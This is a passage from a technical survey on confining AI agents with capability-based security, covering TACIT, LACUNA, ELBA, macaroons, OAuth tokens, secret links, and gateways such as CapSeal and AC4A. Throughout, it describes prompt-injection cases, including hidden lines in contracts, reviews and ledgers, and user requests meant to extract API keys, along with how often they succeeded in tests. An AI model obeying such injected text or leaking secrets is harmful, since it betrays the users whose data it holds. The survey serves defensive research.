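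- The scoring should not use the same file as the policy. Safin and colleagues checked for this problem by adding a policy written without access to the scoring labels, and got the same protection.

The researcher could then compare four designs. In the first, all the agents share one set of rights. In the second, each agent has its own account and ACL entries. In the third, each agent has a table of permitted names, as in CapScope. In the fourth, each agent has references to only the resources it may use. None of the studies above compared all four.

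If the last three designs enforce the same permissions, they should refuse the same direct requests. They might differ when one agent acts for another. Suppose the runner asks the patcher to edit `src/auth/keys.py`. With accounts or a table of names, the edit would be allowed because the patcher itself has permission to edit source files. If the patcher had to use a reference supplied by whoever asked for the edit, the runner couldn't provide one, so the edit would fail. A test that includes only direct requests would miss this difference.

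Hagverdiyev's replay method would work for the designs that use file names. It would work less well for the fourth design, because a model that sees a short list of references may make different requests from one that can write any path, so that comparison would need many fresh runs. The researcher should also record how much work each design takes to set up, including any new accounts and list entries.

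## Can agents write their actions in a capability-safe language?

An agent can work with actual references if it writes short programs in a capability-safe language. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes TACIT, a system that does this with Scala 3. The agent sends TACIT Scala code instead of a series of tool calls. The compiler checks the code before any of it runs and rejects it if it uses a right it wasn't given. The agent then reads the error message and tries again. Code that passes can reach files, other programs and the network only through TACIT's library.

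Existing agents can use TACIT without modification because it connects to them like any other tool. But lampepfl's *TACIT*, the project's code repository, recommends switching off the agent's built-in tools for files, commands and web pages. An agent that kept those tools could bypass the compiler.

### Rights that appear in types

In earlier capability languages such as E, a function can keep a reference and use it later, and the function's type doesn't show this. Scala's capture checking adds the missing information. A type can include a capture set, which lists the capabilities that a value of that type might use. Suppose `summary` is a capability for writing one file:

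```scala
val count: String -> Int           = text => text.length
val save:  String ->{summary} Unit = text => summary.write(text)
```

`count` only measures the length of a text, so its capture set is empty. Odersky and colleagues call such a function pure, because it can't affect anything outside itself. `save` writes to the file, so its type must mention `summary`. The compiler can usually infer these sets. A set must include every capability the function uses, and may include some it doesn't use.

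Type casts and reflection would break this guarantee, because they let code drop a capability from a value's type. The agent's code therefore has to be written in Scala's *Safe Mode*, which forbids those features and allows calls only to libraries considered safe. Odersky and colleagues write that the compiler enforces these rules. But according to one version of the repository's instructions, TACIT still searched the code for forbidden patterns, and its developers planned to switch to the compiler's check. Searching for patterns is weaker, as the attacks on Caja showed.

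### A right that ends with its block

A program gets access to a directory by calling `requestFileSystem`, and the access lasts only for the block of code that follows:

```scala
// Accepted: the block returns plain text
val terms = requestFileSystem("contracts") { fs =>
  fs.access("contract-a").read()
}

// Rejected: the block returns a function that still needs fs
val later = requestFileSystem("contracts") { fs =>
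  () => fs.access("contract-b").read()
}
```

The rejected program would keep a function that could read contract-b after the block finishes. That function's capture set contains `fs`, which isn't defined outside the block, so the program doesn't compile. Access therefore ends with the block, without a forwarder or a search for copies, because no program that keeps a copy can run, but nobody can withdraw access before the block finishes.

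Inside the block, code still names files with strings, and the library checks at run time that each file is in the permitted directory. The agent's code chooses which directory, websites and outside commands to request. The type checker accepts any choice, so something else has to refuse requests that are too broad. Glama's *TACIT* describes ATC, a coding agent built on TACIT that denies access by default and can grant it temporarily or for one session.

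### Data the model can process but not read

TACIT can also put secret data in a wrapper called `Classified`. Code can work on the contents only by passing a function to the wrapper's `map` method, which accepts only pure functions:

```scala
val terms: Classified[String] = readClassified("contract-a")

terms.map(text => text.length)          // accepted
terms.map(text => summary.write(text))  // rejected
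```

The contract's length is returned in its own wrapper. Writing the text to a file fails because `summary` is in the function's capture set, and printing the text or sending it to a website would fail for the same reason. The compiler confines a single function roughly as a KeyKOS factory confined a whole program. If the agent prints a wrapped value, the model receives only `Classified(****)`, while the user's terminal shows the real text.

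The main example from Odersky and colleagues is also a comparison of contracts. A developer gives the agent a database of contracts, one output file, a function that compares texts, and a second model that has no tools. The agent's main model writes a program that fetches the contracts, compares them, has the second model summarize the differences, and saves the result. The main model never receives the contracts' text, so it can't leak the terms, and a line hidden in a contract can't lead it to open the salary list. The second model reads the text, so a hidden line could still lead it to misstate a price.

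### Tests with secrets and hidden instructions

Odersky and colleagues tested the wrapper on a small software project that included API keys and confidential documents. They ran 120 trials by pairing each of 12 ordinary tasks with 10 hidden instructions. In another 11 trials, the user made a malicious request, such as asking for all the keys or posing as an administrator. They counted a trial as safe if no secret appeared in the agent's output.

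| | Claude Sonnet 4.6, wrapper | Claude Sonnet 4.6, no wrapper | MiniMax M2.5, wrapper | MiniMax M2.5, no wrapper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, hidden instructions (120 trials) | 100% | 100% | 100% | 97.5% |
| Safe, malicious requests (11 trials) | 100% | 81.8% | 100% | 27.3% |
| Safe, all 131 trials | 100% | 98.5% | 100% | 91.6% |
| Ordinary tasks completed | 99.2% | 83.3% | 90.0% | 88.3% |

Ten of the 13 leaks followed malicious requests, so the lowest percentages come from very few trials. The wrapper is meant to keep secrets from the main model and the company that runs it. It wouldn't keep them from a malicious user at the terminal, because the terminal displays the real text.

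None of the baselines was an identity-based system. The agent without the wrapper could read every secret file. Running the agent under an account with no access to those files would also have prevented the leaks, but the agent couldn't then have done legitimate tasks such as summarizing a confidential incident report. A local model running under a second account, which could read the secrets but not use the network, might have done as well as TACIT in this test. However, it would need a separate process for work that TACIT does in one function.

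Odersky and colleagues have a good argument against relying on a single sandbox. The sandbox may allow an agent to read a secret file and to contact its cloud model, and the agent can then leak the secret by reading the file and sending its contents to the model.

Odersky and colleagues also ran TACIT on the four standard parts of AgentDojo with two other models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. One of about 1,900 attacks succeeded. The user had asked the agent to book a certain hotel, and an attacker had added a recommendation for a different hotel to the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews, including the recommendation. Odersky and colleagues blame AgentDojo's scoring, which checks for the attacker's text in the answer. That seems fair, since the user had reason to see the reviews.

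In these runs, functions that read emails, messages or reviews returned wrapped text, so most of the attackers' instructions didn't reach the main model. The protection therefore came largely from keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions, and less from withholding rights. Odersky and colleagues didn't report a run without any defense, so it is unclear how many of the attacks would have worked without one.

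### The cost to ordinary work

In two tests of ordinary work, agents did about as well when they wrote Scala as when they didn't. On τ²-bench, which simulates conversations with airline and retail customers, three models each solved more tasks by writing Scala than by making ordinary tool calls, with gains of 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points. Odersky and colleagues think that typed results and compiler errors gave the models clearer information. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software issues, MiniMax M2.5 solved 41.7 percent with TACIT and 43.3 percent without it, a difference of five issues.

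The compiler rarely forced agents to retry a program on τ²-bench. Between 0.3 and 7.9 percent of programs needed a retry, depending on the model and the type of customer, and those programs needed 1.1 to 1.4 retries on average. Checking a program took less than a second.

But the τ²-bench agents could call every customer-service function, so this test measured the effect of writing Scala more than the effect of limiting the agents' rights. The AgentDojo results are better evidence of how hiding data affects performance. TACIT completed between 40 and 69 percent of tasks there. Odersky and colleagues compared it with CaMeL, an earlier system in which a model plans the work as a restricted Python program and an interpreter tracks where each piece of data came from. They describe the two as comparable, but the results varied widely. With o4-mini, TACIT completed 53 percent of the office tasks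 and CaMeL 81 percent. With Gemini, TACIT completed 64 percent of the travel tasks and CaMeL 1 percent.

TACIT also takes some work to set up. The reusable library has about 1,000 lines of code, and the airline and retail interfaces needed a few hundred lines each. Odersky and colleagues point out that these interfaces are about as long as the tool descriptions they replace, and that agents can help write them.

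### What the compiler can't check

The compiler's guarantees end when a program starts an outside command, because the command doesn't follow Scala's rules. Odersky and colleagues recommend allowing only specific safe commands and adding a sandbox. Their suggested commands include sbt, Scala's build tool, but sbt runs code from the project it builds, so an attacker who can change the project may not need to trick the model.

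Some library code has to use features that safe mode forbids. A programmer can mark such code as safe, and the compiler then trusts it without checking. One wrong mark could create a security hole, as could a mistake in Joe-E's list of approved Java methods. The second model must also not carry text from one request to the next, and the type system can't verify that it doesn't.

A pure function can leak a little information through timing. For example, it could run longer if a contract's price is above a certain amount, and code outside the wrapper could measure the delay. TACIT also doesn't prevent wrong answers, or harmful actions that the agent is allowed to take. Scala's developers still describe capture checking as "highly experimental and unstable".

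### LACUNA

TACIT checks each program the agent submits, but ordinary software outside Scala still runs the agent. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, put the model's work inside a larger Scala program. A developer leaves a gap in the program and states what type of value should fill it:

```scala
val price: Double = agent("find the yearly price in the contract")
```

When the program reaches this line, the model writes code to produce the number. The compiler checks that code as if the developer had written it there, so the code can use only the variables and functions available at that point. The new code can contain further `agent` calls, which the compiler checks in the same way.

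If any part of the generated code fails LACUNA's check, none of it runs. Suppose a model writes code that subtracts 50 from an account balance and then returns text where the program needs a number. A system that finds the mistake only when the code runs would already have changed the balance. LACUNA rejects the code before the balance changes. Code that passes the check could still fail halfway through for another reason.

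LACUNA also makes the `Classified` wrapper more flexible. Inside `map`, a trusted local model can write new code after it has seen the secret text. The model can tailor this code to an unusual contract, but the code must still be pure, so it can't send the contract anywhere.

These features came with a larger drop in task success on τ²-bench. DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 76 percent of 392 tasks with LACUNA and 90 percent with ordinary tool calls. That 14-percentage-point loss is substantial, though Zhao and colleagues call the result "on par". The setup differed from TACIT's in several ways, including the models, so the two results don't show which design is better. Weaker models can also fail to write valid Scala. The compiler rejected 3 percent of the code that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote for retail tasks but 89 percent of its code for telecom tasks.

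Eight of about 1,900 AgentDojo attacks succeeded against LACUNA. Zhao and colleagues note that LACUNA can't stop an attacker from getting the model to misuse a capability its task requires.

### Tracking what a program has read

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) describes a similar system called ELBA, built in Haskell, a language in which a program's type shows what kinds of outside effects it can have. To read a file, the agent's program needs a value of type `Path`, which it can derive only from a directory it was given. A program that tries to read `"/etc/passwd"` doesn't compile, because that is text, not a `Path`.

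ELBA can also use LIO, an existing Haskell library that labels each running computation with the sources it has read. LIO blocks any action that the policy doesn't allow once the computation has read those sources. This is a form of provenance tracking, which is hard to apply to a language model. ELBA avoids part of this difficulty by having a sub-agent read a contract in a separate model call and return a sealed result. The main program can pass that result to a suitable tool without opening it, so its own label doesn't change. The sub-agent can still use tools, within the limits of its label.

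Zhou and colleagues tested ELBA on AgentDojo's Slack tasks with four models. All four resisted every standard attack even without a policy, so these attacks couldn't show whether the policy worked. The researchers then made the attacks harsher by replacing a sub-agent's instructions with the attacker's text whenever it read an injection. Each model faced 735 such attacks:

| | With policy | Without policy |
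|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks per model | 0 | 114 to 310 |
| Tasks completed | 40% to 48% | 67% to 76% |

AgentDojo's scorer counted 29 runs with the policy as successful attacks, but Zhou and colleagues checked them by hand and found no violations. This test is more demanding than TACIT's because it doesn't depend on whether the model can recognize an attack. However, it tested the labels and not the `Path` values, so it supports tracking influence but provides little evidence about file capabilities. It also had no identity-based baseline. ELBA with its policy completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL under the standard attacks, but took about three times as long.

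Types can also prevent some wrong answers. In another experiment, ELBA's agent could add a reference to a bibliography only if it came directly from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. None of the agent's 925 references had a wrong author, year or identifier, compared with 19 of 1,002 from an ordinary agent with web search. ELBA's agent could still have chosen an irrelevant paper.

Other researchers have designed new languages for agents. *ETAS* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lets a developer require a program to request approval before it requests a change to a file. The compiler checks this order where it can, and a monitor checks the remaining cases while the program runs. The rule applies even in a dry run that doesn't change any files, so a developer can catch a missing approval request before using the program on real files. These rules govern kinds of operations and their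 order, which capabilities alone don't do.

In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), Garby, Gordon and Sands prove an information-flow guarantee for every program in a small formal language, including agents that generate and run code. As in the region calculus of Rajani and colleagues, a programmer can explicitly endorse exceptions. The proof also doesn't rule out information leaking through whether a program finishes.

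## What does it take to add capabilities to identity-based services?

Most agents work with email, calendars and other online services that won't be rewritten in Scala. These services typically have accounts, roles that determine what each account may do, and tokens that let other software use an account. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes the resulting access as usually all-or-nothing. To let an agent add one event to a calendar, a user has to give it access to the whole calendar, so the agent could also read or change every other event.

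### What an OAuth token shares with a capability

Many services issue tokens through OAuth. The user logs in on the service's own page and approves a list of permissions, called scopes. The service then gives the agent's software an access token, which the software attaches to every request. The service accepts a request if the token is valid and its scopes cover the operation.

| Property of an object capability | Does a typical OAuth bearer token have it? |
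|---|---|
| Nobody can make one up | yes |
| Holding it is enough to use it | yes |
| It identifies one resource | usually not, because the request names the resource separately |
| The holder can pass on a weaker version | only by asking the service for another token |
| The holder can pass it only along an existing reference | no, anyone who can send text can send the token |
| The owner can end one recipient's access | only if each recipient has a separate token |

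Because the request names the resource separately from the token, a program with a broad token can become a confused deputy. Bucci and colleagues advise the holder of a broad permission to make a narrower one for the one resource it needs, and to send only that. OAuth's token exchange extension supports this by letting software ask the service for a token limited to a particular resource or scope. But the tokens the service issues depend on its policy, as Silverlock notes, so the agent's software can't narrow a token in ways the vendor hasn't provided for.

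### Secret links

A secret link both identifies a resource and grants access to it. For example, anyone who has the unguessable address of a shared document can open the document. Tennison's *Good Practices for Capability URLs* gives examples such as password-reset emails, private calendar addresses and Doodle polls, where guests get one link for voting and the organizer gets another for closing the poll. Guests don't need accounts, and they can forward their link to colleagues the organizer doesn't know.

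Secret links can leak because most software doesn't treat web addresses as secrets. Tennison lists many ways this can happen. Browsers save the address in their history and may send it to a server that checks for phishing. Web servers write it to their logs. When a visitor follows a link from the page to another site, the browser may send that site the page's address. Scripts from other companies can read the address of the page they run on. van Kesteren (2014) wrote on a W3C mailing list that secret links "leak like crazy" unless developers are careful, in reply to John Kemp, who thought that they fit the web's architecture better than passwords and ACLs do.

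*The Tragedy of Convenience* (Danish, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) measured how services use such links in text messages. The researchers collected 33 million messages from public websites that display texts sent to shared phone numbers, and opened the links at least a year later. They confirmed that 701 links, from 177 services, still exposed someone's personal data. At 172 of these services, a visitor needed only the token in the link to see the data. About 46 percent of the 701 links were at least two years old, but this figure doesn't apply to secret links in general, because the researchers had waited for short-lived links to expire.

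At 125 of the services, the tokens contained so little randomness that an attacker might guess other customers' links. The researchers confirmed this for 13 services in limited tests. A guessable link isn't really a capability, because anyone can forge it. A longer random string would fix this, and Tennison recommends at least 120 bits of randomness. Tennison also recommends letting links expire, because a longer string doesn't help if the link leaks.

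People also publish secret links without realizing it. Fortune (2025) reported that Google had indexed over 4,500 shared ChatGPT conversations, even though users had to opt in and saw a warning about search results. Willison listed what users needed to understand before opting in, starting with what a URL is. In August 2026, people found shared Claude conversations through Google, and some reportedly contained the private keys of cryptocurrency wallets. *Some Claude Chats Are Searchable on Google* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's reply that nobody can guess these links and that people who share a conversation make it public. That may be accurate, but it doesn't help someone who thought an unguessable link would stay private.

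### How macaroons work

A macaroon is a token to which any holder can add restrictions, called caveats, without contacting the service that issued it. Birgisson, Politz and colleagues designed macaroons at Google to replace plain bearer tokens (*Macaroons*, 2014). Macaroons rely on HMAC, a standard function that turns a key and a message into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key, or work out the key from the code.

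Suppose a file service gives Alice access to a folder of contracts, and she wants to give her agent permission only to read them. The codes form a chain, in which each one is the key for the next:

```
s0 = HMAC(K,  "token 81")
s1 = HMAC(s0, "folder = contracts")
s2 = HMAC(s1, "operation = read")
```

1. The service has a secret key K. It computes s0 and s1, and gives Alice the text "token 81", the caveat about the folder, and s1.
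2. Alice adds the caveat about reading and computes s2, using s1 as the key. She gives the agent's harness the text, both caveats and s2, but keeps s1 to herself.
3. The harness sends what it received with each request. The service recomputes the chain from K. If the result matches s2, nobody has removed or changed a caveat.
4. The service then checks that every caveat is true of the request.

To delete "operation = read", the harness would have to present s1, which it can't compute from s2. It can still add a caveat such as "file = contract-a" and pass the result to a helper agent. Bucci and colleagues recommend this kind of narrowing, and the holder can do it alone. Without macaroons, Alice would have to relay the agent's requests herself or ask the service for a new token.

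A caveat can also require proof from another service, such as proof that the user is logged in. Alice's software creates a new key and puts two encrypted copies of it in the caveat, one that only the login service can read and one that only the file service can read. Once the user logs in, the login service uses this key to sign a second macaroon, and the harness sends both macaroons with its request. The file service can verify the second macaroon without contacting the login service or learning who the user is.

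Macaroons are still bearer tokens, so a thief can use one within its caveats. Another drawback, which public-key certificates avoid, is that only a service with K can check a macaroon, and anyone with K can also create new ones.

### What Fly.io learned from running macaroons

The hosting company Fly.io calls itself the Internet's largest user of macaroons. In *Macaroons Escalated Quickly* (2024), it said its OAuth tokens had been much too powerful and had taken over two years to replace. In *Operationalizing Macaroons* (2025), it reported that customers mostly ignored the option to restrict their own tokens.

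Fly.io got more use out of macaroons internally. It can lock a token to one server or one customer's virtual machine, so a thief who copies the token can't use it anywhere else. An attacker who takes over a server gets only the tokens used on that server. The company's main programming interface can store customers' passwords and keys but has no permission to read them.

Fly.io had to build a separate token service because thousands of its servers need to check tokens, but it didn't want them all to be able to create tokens. The service has about 5,000 lines of code and keeps the secret keys on isolated hardware. Other servers cache its results, so over 98 percent of checks never reach it. To revoke a token, the service adds the token's identifier to a list, which also disables every token derived from it. The other servers regularly fetch changes to this list, and if they lose contact for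 too long, they discard all their cached results. According to the 2025 post, the system hadn't needed manual repair for over a year. This is the company's account of its own system, but its admission that customers ignored the main feature makes the account more believable.

A vendor could get some of these benefits without abandoning OAuth. Madden (2024) describes OAuth tokens that accept macaroon caveats, such as an earlier expiry time or a smaller scope. But Madden warns that macaroons have no official standard and few people like the library that serves as an unofficial one.

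### A gateway for one email thread

A company can also add capabilities to a service it doesn't control. Suppose an employee wants an agent to draft replies in one email thread with a supplier, and the narrowest token the mail service offers lets its holder read the whole mailbox and send messages. The company can write a gateway, a small program that keeps the token and gives the harness an object for this thread only:

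```js
function makeDrafter(mailbox, threadId, recipient) {
  let active = true;
  const drafter = {
    async draftReply(text) {
      if (!active) throw new Error("Access has ended");
      await mailbox.createDraft({ threadId, to: recipient, text });
      return "saved";
    }
  };
  const stop = () => { active = false; };
  return { drafter, stop };
}
```

`mailbox` can do everything the token allows, but the harness gets only `drafter`. The model writes the text of the reply but can't choose the thread or recipient. `stop` turns the drafter off, like the switch on a forwarder. The drafter returns "saved" instead of the mail service's response, which might contain other information from the mailbox. The gateway should run as a separate process so the harness can't read the token from the gateway's memory.

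The function is short, but it is a small part of what the company has to write:

- A sign-in page where the employee authorizes the gateway, and code that stores and renews the token.
- A picker for choosing the thread, which also grants access to it.
- Limits on the length and format of drafts. Plain text is safest, because a formatted draft could load an image from an attacker's website when the employee opens it.
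- An adapter that shows the model the thread's text and offers the drafter as a tool.
- A log of which agent used which drafter, and for which task.
- Code that calls `stop` when the task ends or the employee leaves the company.

Somebody also has to update the gateway whenever the mail service changes its interface.

The mail service still keeps its own log, which might show that the gateway created a draft in the employee's account at 10:42, but it can't show which agent asked for the draft. An auditor has to find the agent in the gateway's log and match the two entries.

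The gateway makes it harder to get into one mailbox through an agent, but an attacker who took over the gateway would get its tokens and could read and send email as any employee who uses it. The tradeoff is probably worthwhile, because the gateway doesn't run a language model and is much easier to check than an agent. To limit the damage from an attack, the company could also run a separate gateway process for each employee.

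None of this helps if the agent can reach the mailbox another way. The employee's browser may be logged in to webmail, or a mail program may have saved its token in a file that the agent can read. The company has to run the agent where it can't access either, and block its direct connections to the mail service. Silverlock recommends enforcing limits both in the harness and on the network, so that a bug in one doesn't remove the protection of the other.

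Text hidden in the supplier's emails could still influence what the agent writes, so the employee should read each draft before sending it.

### CapSeal's measurements

In *CapSeal*, Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) built a gateway of this kind for web requests and for SSH, a protocol for running commands on other computers. An agent asks the gateway for a handle for a particular action. For web requests, the handle can fix the site, the address and the format of the data. The gateway checks each request against these limits, adds the secret key and sends the request itself. For SSH, the gateway runs only commands that fit an approved template and verifies that it has reached the right computer. A handle works only in the session that requested it, so an outsider can't use a stolen copy, but a helper agent in another session can't use the handle either.

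Jin and colleagues compared CapSeal with two setups that gave the agent the secrets directly:

| | Agent has the secrets (both setups) | CapSeal |
|---|---|---|
| Agent revealed the web service's key when prompted | 100% | 0% |
| Agent revealed the SSH key when prompted | 0% | 0% |
| Action outside the limits succeeded | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate requests completed | 100% | 100% |

Only the first row distinguishes the systems. It shows that an agent can't reveal a key it never had. The third row doesn't show whether CapSeal's limits on actions are useful, because no forbidden action succeeded without them either.

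CapSeal added little delay. The median web request took 0.31 milliseconds with the gateway and 0.16 without it, and the median SSH command took 7.68 milliseconds instead of 7.47. Language models usually take seconds to respond, so an extra fraction of a millisecond wouldn't matter. The tests used local servers and excluded SSH connection setup.

### AC4A's table of permissions

Sharma and Grossman's AC4A uses the same permissions to limit agents that call a service's programming interface and agents that click through its web pages. A permission consists of a resource and an action, such as reading the calendar for June 2026. For each kind of call, someone writes a function that works out which permissions the call needs, and AC4A blocks the call if the user hasn't granted them. For web pages, someone writes a file that matches parts of the page to permissions, and AC4A covers the forbidden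 parts with dark boxes before the agent sees the page.

In a demonstration with Outlook Calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet, an agent with permission to read June's events couldn't read July's or add an event in June. It could search for flights but couldn't book flight DL 1847 until the user allowed that booking. Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests by hand and didn't measure success rates or delays, so the demonstration shows only that the checks work in these cases.

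AC4A checks names against a table, so it is closer to a detailed ACL than to a set of object capabilities. On web pages, it also lets the agent see anything that no rule mentions, so a forgotten rule may expose private data. The email drafter has the opposite default, because it has only the operations that someone has written.

### Names and coarse permissions

Existing interfaces expect names, such as dates, file identifiers and email addresses. Somebody has to write code that replaces each name with a reference or checks it, much as programmers had to adapt Unix software to Capsicum. AC4A uses rules for this, and Sharma and Grossman call writing and maintaining them its most significant practical limitation. They wrote working rules for Outlook Calendar without Microsoft's help, but those rules could stop working whenever Microsoft changes the page. A wrong rule can also grant too much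 access. If a rule describes a call as reading only January's events, but the call also reads half of February's, AC4A will let an agent with access only to January's events make the call.

Secret links avoid separate names, but they are awkward for websites with many connected pages because each page needs its own secret address. Tennison describes how the storage system Tahoe-LAFS gives a folder one secret that covers everything inside it. This is easier to use but grants more access.

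A gateway can offer narrower permissions than the service does only if someone has programmed the distinction. AC4A has no condition for amounts, so it can't easily limit an agent to purchases under $200. If a user lets an agent change one calendar event, the agent may be able to delete another event on the same day. Fly.io also found that some roles are awkward to express when caveats can only remove permissions.

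### Compliance rules and access reviews

Some regulations require organizations to identify their users. The security rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, requires a unique name or number for each user of electronic health records. A hospital would struggle to comply if anyone with a secret link could open a patient's file. But the rule doesn't prohibit capabilities that people receive after logging in, as long as the hospital keeps track of who received each one.

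It is unclear how often such rules keep companies from using capabilities. Danish and colleagues found services that exposed data through links, and at least 19 of them were in finance, where regulation is usually strict. Those links were poor practice, but they show that financial companies sometimes give people access without checking who they are.

Access reviews are a more practical difficulty. Administrators' tools typically list accounts and their permissions, but a reviewer can't list everyone who has a copy of a macaroon or other bearer token. A gateway can keep such a list because it creates every object itself. AC4A shows all current permissions on one screen, but a reviewer could still make a mistake. If an agent has one permission to read the calendar for all of 2026 and a separate one for October, it can still read October's entries after the reviewer removes the October permission.

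Silverlock proposes reviewing permissions for each kind of task instead of each agent. Software would compare what agents were allowed to do with what they did, and suggest removing permissions that went unused in many successful runs. A person would approve each change, which would apply only to future tasks. The person has to be careful, because an unused permission may be needed in a rare emergency, and an attacker could repeat a forbidden request until it looks like a normal need.

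### Lost and leaked tokens

If everyone receives the same secret link, the owner can't cancel it for just one person. Tennison suggests giving each person a separate link, which works as long as the owner remembers who got which.

Someone who loses the only link to a document usually has to log in to an account to get a new one. Fly.io's customers face less risk from stolen tokens, because most of their macaroons have a caveat that requires a login. The company says such a token is almost safe to email.

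The email gateway avoids most of these problems because the model never sees the token and the employee can log in and create another drafter if the harness crashes.

### Why vendors rarely change

Vendors can be slow to fix even serious leaks. Danish and colleagues tried to warn the services whose links exposed personal data. Only 18 acknowledged the warnings, and seven had fixed the problem by the time the paper appeared. Many suspected a scam, and most offered no public way to report a security problem. A vendor that doesn't fix such a leak is unlikely to redesign its permissions for other people's agents.

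Customer demand might change that, but Fly.io's customers showed little interest in restricting their own tokens. Agents could increase the demand, since their software can automate the tedious work of adding caveats. A common standard would also reduce the work for each vendor. Bucci and colleagues expect progress on standards to be slow, because companies try to add features that favor their own products, and the rest of the industry uses improvised solutions in the meantime.

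### Combining identity and capabilities

The email example uses both identity and capabilities. By logging in, the employee shows that they may give access to this mailbox. The drafter then limits each call without checking who is making it.

Silverlock's Agent Access Model applies a similar division to a whole company. Each kind of task has a template that lists what an agent may use. When a task starts, the system keeps only the permissions in the template that the person and the agent's service also have, then applies the data owner's rules. The result limits what the agent can do during that task. Agents doing the same kind of task share a template, so the company can run thousands of agents with a handful of templates.

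In Silverlock's example, an agent compares a payment company's report with two ledgers every night and posts a summary to the finance team:

1. The agent starts with access to the report, the ledgers, the payment company's support desk and the finance team's channel.
2. When the report arrives, the Trust Ratchet removes access to the payment company and its support desk before the model can read the report.
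3. A line hidden in a ledger tells the agent to attach the full account history to a support request. The agent tries, and the harness refuses.
4. The agent submits its results in a fixed format that allows numbers and a status but no free text. A trusted program stores them and returns an identifier.
5. The agent can post only by supplying that identifier, and the summary always goes to the finance channel.

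The last step is close to an object capability, because the identifier refers to one stored result and works only for this task. The other steps mostly check names against a list of permissions. Silverlock gives no test results for the model.

Fly.io checks identity later, when someone uses a token. If an employee's login stops working, so do the tokens that depend on it. But unattended software can't log in, so Fly.io removes the login caveat from its token after checking that the user could have met it. Fly.io can then lock the new token to one machine. These tokens usually have no expiry date, so the company has to revoke them when a program no longer needs access.

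Both designs are harder to apply when several people share an agent. Suppose Alice is allowed to see revenue figures and Bob is not. The agent uses the figures to answer Alice's question, and then Bob asks something similar. Every file access was legitimate, but the model has read the figures and could repeat them to Bob. Silverlock doesn't think anyone can fully solve this today. A company can run separate agents for Alice and Bob, or it can limit a shared agent to what both are allowed to see, which makes it less useful to Alice.
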